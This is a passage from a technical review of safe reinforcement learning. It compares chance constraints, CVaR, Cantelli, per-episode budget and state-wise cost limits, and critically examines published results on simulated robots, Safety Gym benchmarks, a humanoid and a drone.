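SPG-REINFORCE earned about the same return as the cumulative constraint, and SPG-Actor-Critic came close to the unconstrained return.

The meaning of the 89.0% depends on the limit in the cumulative constraint, which Chen and colleagues give only as 95%. If they required the lander to be safe in 95% of its steps on average, the two methods had different requirements, and the lander could break the speed cap for 50 steps in every 1,000-step episode and still satisfy the cumulative constraint. The unconstrained lander may also have satisfied it. That lander broke the cap in 15.7% of episodes, so it would have met the limit if it was too fast for less than about 30% of the steps in those episodes.

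The experiment may instead have used the tightened limit, which here would require 99.995% of steps to be safe. The union bound guarantees that every policy within this limit is safe in at least 95% of episodes, so an average of 89.0% would mean that training had failed to meet the constraint. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a policy within a properly tightened limit is less safe than one under a chance constraint.

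Their last experiment used two Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals without entering hazards. They trained ten policies with each method and evaluated each policy five times.

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety (%) | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
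| Chance constraint | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

The direct method has better averages in both tasks, but in PointGoal1 the spreads are far larger than the difference in return. If the spreads in CarGoal1 are standard deviations, eight unconstrained policies at 99.85% and two at 0% would produce exactly 79.88 ± 39.94. Nine policies near 99.3% and one at 0% would produce almost exactly the figures for the cumulative constraint. The ten-point difference in safety between the two constrained methods may therefore come from a single failed run.

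It is also unclear what the safety column measures. Fifty single-episode evaluations would give a multiple of 2%, so they couldn't produce the reported 94.30%. Either each evaluation covered several episodes, or the figures are percentages of safe steps. In the second case, they don't measure what the chance constraint limits.

### Longer episodes

Chen and Paternain (2024), from the same group, report in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the direct gradient works poorly in long episodes. They attribute this to its high variance, since every action is judged by the outcome of the entire episode. As a compromise, they give the agent a safety bonus at each step if it has been safe for the last six steps, including the current one. A window of one step gives the familiar count of safe steps, and a window as long as the episode gives the product $G$,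 with a single bonus at the end.

They tested all three methods on a ball and a car in three tasks each, with 200-step episodes and a target of 95% safe episodes. In their algorithm as written, the multiplier depends on the share of fully safe episodes regardless of the window, so the methods have the same target but different learning signals. Each table cell gives the return, then the share of safe episodes.

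| Task | No constraint | Count of safe steps | Six-step window | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 1,335.5 / 0% | 373.8 / 60% | 379.9 / 87% | 3.1 / 61% |
| Ball, circle | 204.0 / 17% | 103.3 / 63% | 142.9 / 84% | 18.1 / 81% |
| Ball, reach | 6.3 / 32% | 0.9 / 66% | 1.5 / 80% | −0.7 / 76% |
| Car, run | 515.7 / 0% | 240.7 / 56% | 230.3 / 88% | 71.2 / 87% |
| Car, circle | 86.1 / 55% | 54.9 / 75% | 63.7 / 82% | 26.9 / 96% |
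| Car, reach | 4.5 / 71% | 1.2 / 89% | 1.7 / 88% | 0.0 / 97% |

Training on the whole episode was at least as safe as training on the count in every task, but it lost most of the return. The worst case was the ball's running task, where the return fell to 3.1 and safety barely improved. The multiplier starts at 0, so training first moves towards the unconstrained policy, which never completes a safe episode in this task. The agent then almost never receives the bonus for a fully safe episode.

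This may explain why the direct method did so much better in Lunar Lander. The unconstrained lander was already safe in 84.3% of episodes, so training had plenty of safe and unsafe episodes to compare. A designer might get the benefits of both methods by training on the step count first and switching to the chance constraint once most episodes are safe, although none of these experiments tried this.

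The six-step window did better than the count on both measures in four of the six tasks, probably because its signal is denser. The windowed constraint isn't a closer match to the 5% requirement. Chen and Paternain prove that a policy is safe in 95% of episodes if the expected number of windows containing an unsafe step is at most 0.05. But one touch in the middle of a trip makes six windows unsafe, so the delivery robot could touch the crate on only 1 trip in 120, compared with 1 in 20 under the ordinary tightened limit.

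### Giving up on some trips

Even when a policy satisfies a chance constraint exactly, some of the permitted failures can be deliberate. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* simulates a delivery robot that has to save energy and reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60%. Under the usual formulation, the robot abandons some deliveries and takes a long, safe route on the rest. The chance constraint permits this, and the abandoned trips lower the average energy use.

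The paper addresses this by leaving the energy use of unsafe trips out of the objective, so a policy can no longer score better by failing after using little energy. Average energy use on successful trips fell from 21.8 to 19.7 in 1,000 simulations. The new problem is still a CMDP if the state includes the energy used so far and whether the robot has failed. Leaving out this energy seems right for a drone that has crashed, because its battery use no longer matters, but energy use still matters for a robot that bumps a crate and carries on.

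### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues set out to bring chance constraints to real robots. Their method, RSGF-RL, works with any constraint on the expected value of a function of the whole episode, including expected costs and collision probabilities. Let $C(\theta)$ be the constraint function minus its limit, so that a policy is feasible if $C(\theta) \le 0$. At each update, the algorithm looks for a direction $\xi$ in which to change the parameters:

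$$\min_{\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \xi - \nabla J_r(\theta) \bigr\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha\, C(\theta) + \nabla C(\theta)^{\top} \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

It picks the direction closest to the one that raises the return fastest, among those that keep the constraint under control. The middle term is the rate at which $C$ changes along $\xi$, and the designer chooses the positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose there is one parameter, $C$ rises by 1 for each unit of it, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$. If a policy is 0.02 below the limit, the parameter can rise at a rate of at most about 0.02. If the policy is at the limit, the parameter cannot rise, and if it is 0.02 over, the parameter must fall at a rate of at least about 0.02. Unlike primal-dual training, the method doesn't need a multiplier to build up first.

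Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out feasible stays within a small margin of feasibility throughout training, and an infeasible one comes within the same margin. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error, which shrinks as the number of episodes per update grows. A neural network requires a very large number of episodes. Their humanoid policies for squatting and crawling each have more than 160,000 parameters. If every component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take over 500 million episodes per update. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition.

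Learning tended to stall when they used the chance constraint directly, so they trained on the smoothed per-step cost described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each update for squatting and crawling used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots. Those steps covered about half a second of a ten-second episode, and the drone's covered a quarter of a second. An algorithm can add up costs over such fragments, but it can't determine from one fragment whether the whole episode was safe.

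The update starts with an ordinary step of PPO, the standard learning algorithm. If that step satisfies the condition on $\xi$, the method takes it unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest direction that satisfies the condition.

The first robot was the Unitree G1, a humanoid. In the walking task, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit how far it leaned, and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. In squatting, the base had to stay above 0.4 metres, and in crawling, the base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres. Mestres and colleagues trained five policies for each task and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the quantity a chance constraint limits. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than plain PPO and a similar final reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which plain PPO broke. Plain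 PPO had the same task reward but no safety term, so these results mainly show that the constraint has an effect.

The squatting task is a harder test because it compares RSGF-RL with other ways of handling safety. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, at nearly the same reward. But PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL on both safety and reward when the penalty had the right weight. Mestres and colleagues reply that the right weight varies a lot between tasks and that nobody knows how to choose it in advance.

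The second robot was a Crazyflie, a small drone that flew to a new target every five seconds while some obstacles moved at random and others came straight at it. This time the PPO baseline was penalized for collisions and near misses, but it still traded safety for reward. RSGF-RL kept violations low throughout training and performed the task about as well as PPO. Larger penalties made PPO unstable, though Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped.

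They add that RSGF-RL has no penalty weight and that its own parameters needed little tuning for the drone. However, $\alpha$ was 5,000 times as large for the drone (0.1) as for the humanoid (0.00002). A designer with a third robot would therefore have little idea which value to try first, and they raise much the same objection to penalties.

The policies for both robots then ran on real hardware without further training. The drone dodged approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues give no violation rates for these runs, so the runs show that the policies transfer but not how often they fail.

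### Why training still counts unsafe steps

Mestres and colleagues' method accepts chance constraints and their proof covers them, but they still trained on a cost per step. This suggests that expected cost persists largely for a practical reason. The number of steps that incur a cost differs between a bad policy and a slightly better one, and an algorithm can update its estimate of that number from half a second of experience. The chance of a collision is closer to what the designer wants to limit, but early in training it may be close to 1 for every policy the algorithm tries.

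Some recent work tries to keep the requirement but make the cost signal more informative by giving each step its own cost. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), a network predicts an episode's total cost after each step, and the step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 when the delivery robot takes a corner too fast, that step gets a cost of 0.7, well before any contact. As long as the step costs in every episode add up to the true total, the constraint is unchanged for every policy. *TraCeS* (2025) also starts from a single safe-or-unsafe label per episode. It splits the predicted probability that the agent has not yet violated the constraint into one factor per step, and derives each step's cost from these factors. Both methods depend on accurate predictions, and the network still needs both safe and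 unsafe episodes to learn from.

The sparse signal is much less of a problem after training, because a designer can run the finished policy many times and count the trips with a collision. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) includes such a test in its algorithm. The algorithm trains on whole-episode violations, much as Chen and colleagues do, then computes an upper confidence bound on the violation probability. It accepts the policy only if that bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports the problem as unresolved. A designer who trains on unsafe steps can apply the same test to the finished policy.

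## What do stricter kinds of constraint preserve, and at what price?

A chance constraint limits how often the robot collides. Other alternatives to the expected-cost constraint replace the average over episodes, the sum over steps, or both. The table shows the lowest cost limit that each of the delivery robot's two policies meets under six constraint functions, using the indicator cost. Policy A scrapes along the crate for 20 steps in 1 episode out of 20, and policy B brushes it for one step in every episode.

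| What the limit applies to | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost (the CMDP) | 1 | 1 |
| Average total cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 1 |
| Mean total cost plus 4.36 standard deviations | 20 | 1 |
| Total cost of every episode | 20 | 1 |
| Average over episodes of the highest cost at any step | 0.05 | 1 |
| Highest cost at any step of any episode | 1 | 1 |

Three of the five alternatives favor policy B, even though it hits the crate on every trip. They limit how bad an episode can be, and an episode with only one unsafe step counts as mild. A stricter constraint can therefore match the requirement "do not hit the crate" less closely than the constraint it replaces.

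### The average of the worst episodes

Suppose 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100, so the average is 10. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes. Here it is 100 for the worst 10% and 50 for the worst 20%, because half of the episodes in that 20% have a cost of 0. When $\varepsilon = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a CMDP risk-averse by limiting CVaR instead of the mean.

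With $C$ for the total cost of an episode, the standard formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\max(0,\, C-\eta)\bigr]\right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold that separates the worst episodes from the rest. For the worst 20% in the example, $\eta = 0$ gives $0 + 5 \times 10 = 50$ and $\eta = 100$ gives 100, so the minimum is 50. An algorithm can run a batch of episodes, sort them by cost to find the threshold, average the excess above it, and raise a Lagrange multiplier if the result is over the limit.

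A CVaR constraint at the 5% level limits the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to $d$, so at most 5% of episodes can have a cost above $d$. To bound collisions this way, the designer needs a $d$ below 1, because a single unsafe step already has a cost of 1. All the unsafe steps then fall within the worst 5% of episodes, so the average cost of those episodes is $J_c(\pi)/0.05$, and the constraint is equivalent to limiting the expected cost to $0.05\,d$. This is slightly stricter than the tightened limit from the union bound. CVaR is more useful with a graded cost, such as impact energy, when the designer cares how severe the worst episodes are.

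CVaR is still an average. Ten episodes with a cost of 100 each have the same average as nine with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 910.

The main drawback of stricter constraints is that they need more data. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), an early treatment, notes that an algorithm has to estimate the threshold, the average beyond it and the gradient of that average. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, only five episodes in a batch of 100 contribute to the average. *Return Capping* (2025) addresses the same problem for agents that maximize the CVaR of their return. Existing gradient methods discard most episodes, including the best ones, so the agent can't learn from its successes. *Return Capping* keeps every episode but caps high returns, and proves that the capped problem is equivalent to the original if the cap is set correctly.

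### Using the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate the risk of a costly episode from the whole batch. They want the total cost to exceed $d$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes. Cantelli's inequality states that a random quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds its mean $\mu$ by $\lambda$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$. Setting $\lambda = d - \mu$ and requiring this bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

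$$\mu(\pi) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\;\,\sigma(\pi) \;\le\; d.$$

The factor multiplying $\sigma$ is 4.36 for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 7 for $\varepsilon = 2\%$. The next table gives the lowest limit that the policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 costly ones meets under each of three constraints.

| $\varepsilon$ | At most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes over the limit | CVaR | Cantelli |
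|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 141 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 | 70 |

For every policy, the entries never decrease from left to right. As Tangri and Calliess explain, the Cantelli limit must account for the worst distribution with the given mean and variance, so any policy that meets it also meets the other two.

The Cantelli limit can be very strict for collisions. Suppose the designer wants collisions on at most 5% of trips and sets $d$ just below 1. If each collision lasts one step, the limit is almost exact and allows collisions on nearly 5% of trips. If each lasts 20 steps, it allows them on only about 1 trip in 7,600, compared with 1 in 400 under the tightened limit on expected cost. The Cantelli limit is stricter here because the variance grows with the square of the collision's length.

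The variance isn't a sum of step costs, so a standard algorithm can't estimate it directly. Tangri and Calliess record the cost so far, $y_t$, in the state and add a second cost of $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$ per step (without discounting). For a three-step scrape at 1 per step, the second cost is 1, then 3, then 5, which add up to $3^2$. Its expected total is therefore $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the variance. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated return within a *trust region*, a set of policies close to the current one, subject to limits on the mean and on the Cantelli expression. If no nearby policy meets the limit on the mean, the algorithm lowers the mean first. If some do but none meets the Cantelli limit, it lowers the Cantelli expression.

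This effort produces a steadier estimate. For a batch of $N$ episodes, the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows like $1/(\varepsilon N)$, which becomes large for strict requirements. For the Cantelli estimate it grows like $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. If the cost is battery use, $f$ is 1 and the estimate stays usable however small $\varepsilon$ is. But if the only cost is contact with a crate, $f$ is the collision probability, and the advantage disappears when collisions are rare. Tangri and Calliess list the need for frequent costs among their method's limitations.

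Stricter constraints also reduce reward. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to save its battery, up to 2% of episodes could exceed the budget, but only 0.2% did, and the return was 81. A method with a CVaR limit achieved a return of 123, but it missed the 2% target because 3.8% of its episodes exceeded the budget.

A designer who relaxes the limit by assuming that costs follow a bell curve, as some earlier methods do, may greatly underestimate how often violations occur. In the battery task, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. A bell curve predicts about one violation in a billion episodes at that distance, but the actual rate was roughly two million times higher.

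### A budget for every episode

Another option is to require every episode to stay within the limit:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t \le d\right) = 1.$$

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) enforces this by adding the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. The budget starts at $d$ and falls by $c_t$ at each step. The robot earns its normal reward until $z_t$ falls below zero. After that, $z_t$ stays negative and the robot receives a fixed penalty $n$ at every step instead. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train in this modified environment because the constraint is now part of it.

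With a budget of 1, a robot that has brushed the crate once has $z_t = 0$ and can drive more carefully for the rest of the trip. A policy without $z_t$ in its state can't adjust in this way. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state in a pendulum task, the policy left part of its budget unused as a safety margin and performed much worse. Having the budget in the state also let them train one policy with a random starting budget in each episode, then use it under different limits without retraining.

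The guarantee depends on an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. Even a tiny chance of exceeding it then makes the expected penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within budget with probability 1. In practice, the penalty has to be finite, so the agent is again optimizing an average. Suppose the penalty is $n = 200$ per step, the value used for the double pendulum, and a shortcut gives the robot 3 more reward but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the budget with ten steps left. The expected penalty is about $0.001 \times 10 \times 200 = 2$, which is less than the 3 gained, so the best policy takes the shortcut.

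Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but at 10,000 and 100,000, training got worse and some of these episodes returned. The researchers attribute this to numerical problems.

They describe several trained policies as safe with probability 1, based on 100 test episodes for each of five training runs. Even if all 500 episodes were free of violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The approach also adds a state variable for each constraint, which can increase the amount of training data needed, and it gives no protection while the agent is still learning.

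### Checking each action against the budget

A designer can also enforce a total budget from outside the policy. In the method of Tomashevskiy, a program divides the remaining budget $R_t$ equally among the remaining steps:

$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T+1-t}.$$

(The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The policy, which needs no retraining, proposes an action, and the program predicts its cost. The robot carries out the action if the predicted cost is at most $\tau_t$, and a safer fallback otherwise. The program also multiplies $\tau_t$ by a factor of at most 1 that shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

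With a budget of 10 and 100 steps, the first threshold is 0.1. An approved action never costs more than the remaining budget, so every episode stays within the total if the predictions are right and a fallback is always available. Tomashevskiy reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which requires the thresholds to add up to roughly the budget or less. That condition often fails, but the simpler argument doesn't need it. For example, if the robot incurs no cost, the thresholds are 1/100 of the budget, then 1/99, and so on up to the whole budget, and their sum is 5.2 times the budget.

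Tomashevskiy also writes that the check tightens as costs accumulate, but under the formula only the traffic factor can make it stricter. An approved action uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share for each later step can't shrink. If the robot incurs a cost of 0.05 at each of the first 50 steps, it has 7.5 left for the other 50, and the threshold has risen to 0.15.

With an indicator cost, the check nearly bans contact. For a budget of 1, it blocks policy A's scrape and policy B's brush unless they come at the very end of the trip, when the threshold reaches 1. But a program that predicts only the next step's contact would let a car approach a wall until it was too late to brake, so Tomashevskiy uses costs based on the distance to other vehicles. The guarantee also assumes that every state offers a fallback with a cost low enough to pass the check. In his driving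 simulations, keeping to a cost budget reduced collisions from 8.2% to 0.7% on average but did not eliminate them.

### Can a total become a set of per-step limits?

Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to connect the constraints in their survey. Four of their seven formulations limit an average or a probability: the expected total cost, the expected number of unsafe states, the collision probability, or the expected cost at each step. The other three must hold with probability 1. One limits the total cost, and the other two limit each step's cost, either by a fixed number or by one that can change over time.

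Their lemma defines the remaining budget at step $t$ as

$$\eta_t = \gamma^{-t}\left(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k\right).$$

The total cost stays within $d$ exactly when each cost $c_t$ is at most the remaining budget $\eta_t$. For example, with a budget of 2, no discounting and costs of 1, 0, 1 and 1, the budgets remaining before each step are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the last cost exceeds its remaining budget, and it raises the total from 2 to 3.

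Wachi and colleagues conclude from this lemma that a limit on every episode's total is a special case of per-step limits that hold with probability 1. This works if the state includes the remaining budget, as in Sootla and colleagues' method, because the limit is then known at each step.

The survey also concludes that a limit on the *expected* total cost is a special case of limits on the expected cost at each step. It sets the limit at step $t$ to the expected remaining budget, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$. But this limit depends on the policy, and the survey's own definition requires a single choice of limits that gives the same set of feasible policies.

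Fixed per-step limits may be unable to reproduce a limit on the expected total, as a two-step episode shows. Suppose the limit on the expected total is 1. One policy has a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another has the reverse. Both satisfy the total limit, so per-step limits that allow both must be at least 1 at each step. But those limits also allow a policy with a cost of 1 at each step, whose total is 2. In this case, an engineer who replaces the total limit with fixed per-step limits must either exclude some acceptable policies or admit some unacceptable ones. Per-step limits that add up to the total limit are the cautious choice, because any policy that satisfies them also satisfies the total limit.

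The error doesn't affect the survey's practical advice that requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 usually increases safety and reduces reward.

### A limit at every step

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another survey, treats state-wise constraints as hard limits on the cost itself rather than on its expectation. With an indicator cost and any limit below 1, such a constraint forbids ever touching the crate, so policies A and B both violate it.

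Methods that train policies under state-wise constraints often use a weaker condition. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a limit on the expected cost at each step, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le w$. Suppose policy B brushes the crate once per trip, with equal probability at each of the 100 steps. The expected cost is then 0.01 at every step, so a limit of 0.01 allows contact on every trip. This kind of limit prevents safe steps from offsetting unsafe ones within an episode, but it still averages the cost of each step over episodes, so contact at a given step in one episode can be offset by other episodes that are safe at that step.

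Handling a separate constraint for each step takes too much computation in long episodes, so Zhao and colleagues limit the expected maximum instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max_{0\le t\le T} c_t\right] \le w.$$

Their constraint is stricter than the per-step limits, although they present it as a rewriting of those limits. For policy B, the expected maximum is 1, not 0.01. With an indicator cost, the maximum is 1 if the episode contains a collision and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the collision probability and their constraint is the same as a chance constraint.

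To turn the maximum into a sum, they store the highest cost so far, $M_t$, in the state and add up only the increases above it, $\max(c_t - M_t, 0)$. If the costs are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. For an indicator cost, this is the same as the earlier scheme, which counts only the first contact.

Each update maximizes the estimated return within a trust region of size $\rho$. The sum of the current expected maximum, its estimated change and a safety allowance must stay under $w$. The allowance is $2(T+1)\,\epsilon\sqrt{\rho/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. For 100 steps, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the allowance is 1.4. A collision probability can't exceed 1, so the exact rule would reject the update under any useful limit. The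 algorithm that Zhao and colleagues run only approximates the rule, and their proof doesn't cover the approximation.

For a graded cost, the expected maximum still averages over episodes. If the cost is impact speed, a robot that crashes at 5 m/s on 1 trip in 20 has an expected maximum of 0.25 m/s, the same as a robot that nudges something at 0.25 m/s on every trip.

A limit of 0 would remove this offsetting, because costs can't be negative. *Learn With Imagination* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses such a limit. During training, a filter corrects dangerous actions, and the policy incurs an "imaginary" cost for how much more dangerous its proposed action would have been than the corrected one. If the expected maximum of this cost were exactly 0, the filter would practically never have to intervene. Training only approximates this, and the theorem for the learned policy guarantees a safe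 next state only "in expectation". The method also needs a model that predicts the result of each action during training, and its analysis assumes that the result isn't random.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that a limit on the average maximum can hide rare, large violations. They limit the mean of the maximum plus $k$ times its variance. From Cantelli's inequality, they derive that the maximum stays under the limit with probability at least

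$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy has. They assume that $\psi$ is positive. But a robot that stays parked and never touches anything has a maximum of 0 in every episode, with no variance. If such a policy exists, $\psi$ is 0 and so is the guaranteed probability. Multiplying $k$ by the standard deviation, as Tangri and Calliess do in effect, avoids the problem.

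### The peak that a policy can reach

In July 2026, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out to limit the highest cost in any state that a policy has some chance of reaching. This is as strict as a hard state-wise constraint. They consider it difficult to evaluate and possibly too pessimistic, so they replace it with a recursion adapted from reachability. For episodes of fixed length, where they allow a discount factor of 1, it amounts to

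$$V(s) = \max\bigl\{c(s),\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[V(s')]\bigr\},$$

and $V$ must stay under the limit from every starting state. The expectation is now inside the maximum. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that the two versions are equivalent in the deterministic case.

When transitions are random, the recursion's value can fail to reflect a danger at all. Suppose the delivery robot is on a ramp, 0.1 m/s over its speed limit. At the next and last step, there is a 5% chance that its wheels slip and put it 2 m/s over. Otherwise, it is back within the limit. The expected excess at that step is 0.1 m/s, so $V = \max\{0.1,\, 0.1\} = 0.1$, the same as if the wheels could never slip. The average peak excess is 0.195 m/s, and the highest possible is 2 m/s.

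The paper's main theoretical result is that this problem can have a positive duality gap, so the usual Lagrangian methods may not find the best policy. In its example, an agent can stop and receive a reward of 4 at no cost, or continue, receive a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5, and choose again. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 0.4. If the agent continues with probability $q$ at every choice, $V$ is $q/2$, so the limit allows $q$ up to 0.8. The best return is then 25.7, while the Lagrangian bound is 64.8.

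The optimal policy in this example breaks the peak limit in 80% of episodes, because continuing even once incurs a cost of 0.5. Only an agent that always stops immediately would stay within the limit in every episode, and its return would be 4.

The gap in the example arises because the agent has no memory. If the agent records its highest cost so far, as in the method of Zhao, Chen and colleagues, it can continue with probability 0.8 at the first choice and forever after that, since further steps don't raise the peak. Its average peak is then $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and its return is $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 80 = 64.8$, which closes the gap.

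Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead avoid multipliers. In each round, their algorithm compares the policy's lost reward, divided by a constant $\beta$, with its largest estimated excess over the peak limit. If the excess is larger, the update lowers the peak. Otherwise, it raises the reward. They prove that the best policy under this scheme exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\beta$ is at least $1/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)$. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an excess of 0.01, that minimum is 10,000. In their experiments, $\beta$ was 25 for one task and 30,000 for another, so the designer still has to tune this weight.

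### When "never" excludes every policy

Constraints that don't average costs have a more basic problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues call strict per-step safety impractical in a random environment, because the distribution of a step's cost can be unbounded.

Suppose random disturbances push the delivery robot sideways at every step, even when it tries to stand still. The sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the controller corrects it before the next step. If the robot keeps 4 cm from the crate for 100 steps, the chance of contact is about 0.3%. At 8 cm, it is about 1 in 16 trillion. The chance shrinks quickly with distance but never reaches zero, because errors of any size are possible under a bell curve.

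No policy then satisfies a hard state-wise constraint, a true peak limit, or a limit of 0 on every episode's total cost. These constraints also can't rank the policies, because a robot that keeps 8 cm away and one that drives straight into the crate both fail. The infinite penalty used by Sootla and colleagues gives both robots an infinite expected penalty. Their theorem avoids this case by assuming that some optimal policy has a finite expected penalty.

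The other methods are therefore usable partly because they use averages. A robot that stays 8 cm away can meet a small positive limit on CVaR, the Cantelli expression or the expected maximum, because each of these allows contact if it is rare enough.

A designer who wants to guarantee that a violation never happens can instead assume a largest possible disturbance, as some reachability methods do. If the sideways error can't exceed 3 cm, a robot that always aims to stay 4 cm from the crate will never touch it, but the guarantee fails if the robot slips 5 cm on a wet floor.

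## How safe are the policies that training under cost limits produces?

An expected-cost constraint permits some collisions, and training may not find a policy that satisfies it. Researchers check for both problems by running the trained policy for many simulated episodes and recording the total cost of each. Most of these tests use Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium, with 1,000-step episodes and an expected-cost limit of 25.

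### Early tests of the average

Ray and colleagues published the first baselines with Safety Gym in 2019. They trained five algorithms on all 18 environments that have constraints, with three runs each. PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) ignored the costs, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag added a Lagrange multiplier to those two algorithms, and the fifth algorithm was CPO. The table gives results relative to PPO.

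| Algorithm | Return | Excess of average cost over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but earned a third of PPO's return or less. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost, which contradicted the results its inventors reported in 2017. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's remaining excess cost to approximation errors. Limiting cost also reduced return more in cluttered environments. TRPO-Lag earned 51% of PPO's return in the sparser environments and 15% in the denser ones.

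In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aimed for policies with zero cost. They compared five safe learning methods on six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving in traffic, and measured the share of unsafe steps. In a Safety Gym task with eight hazards, an unconstrained policy was unsafe in 5.4% of its steps. A Lagrangian method reduced this to 2.5% but lowered return by 10%, and a method with a separate multiplier for each state reduced it to 1.8% but lowered return by 29%.

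Zhang and colleagues' own method corrects each action the policy proposes with up to 20 small adjustments that each lower the predicted future cost. It reached 0.00% when balancing the pole, but 0.85% when driving. They also trained CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag on the pole task with an expected-cost limit of 0. These policies failed to improve at the task and still incurred costs.

As with policies A and B, neither these shares of unsafe steps nor the 2019 averages distinguish frequent brief violations from rare long ones.

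### The worst tenth of episodes

In October 2026, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming measured how cost is spread across episodes. For *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, they used three navigation tasks to train five algorithms that limit expected cost. In PointGoal1, a robot drives to a series of goals past eight hazard circles. PointGoal2 adds hazards and vases. In PointButton1, the robot must press the right buttons among hazards and moving objects.

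After a million training steps, they ran each policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. This average is the conditional value at risk at the 10% level, or the *tail* for short. They call a policy *tail-safe* if its tail is also at most 25.

The algorithms include CPO and three Lagrangian methods, one built on soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard learning algorithm. FOCOPS also limits expected cost. The last column is derived from the two before it.

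| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
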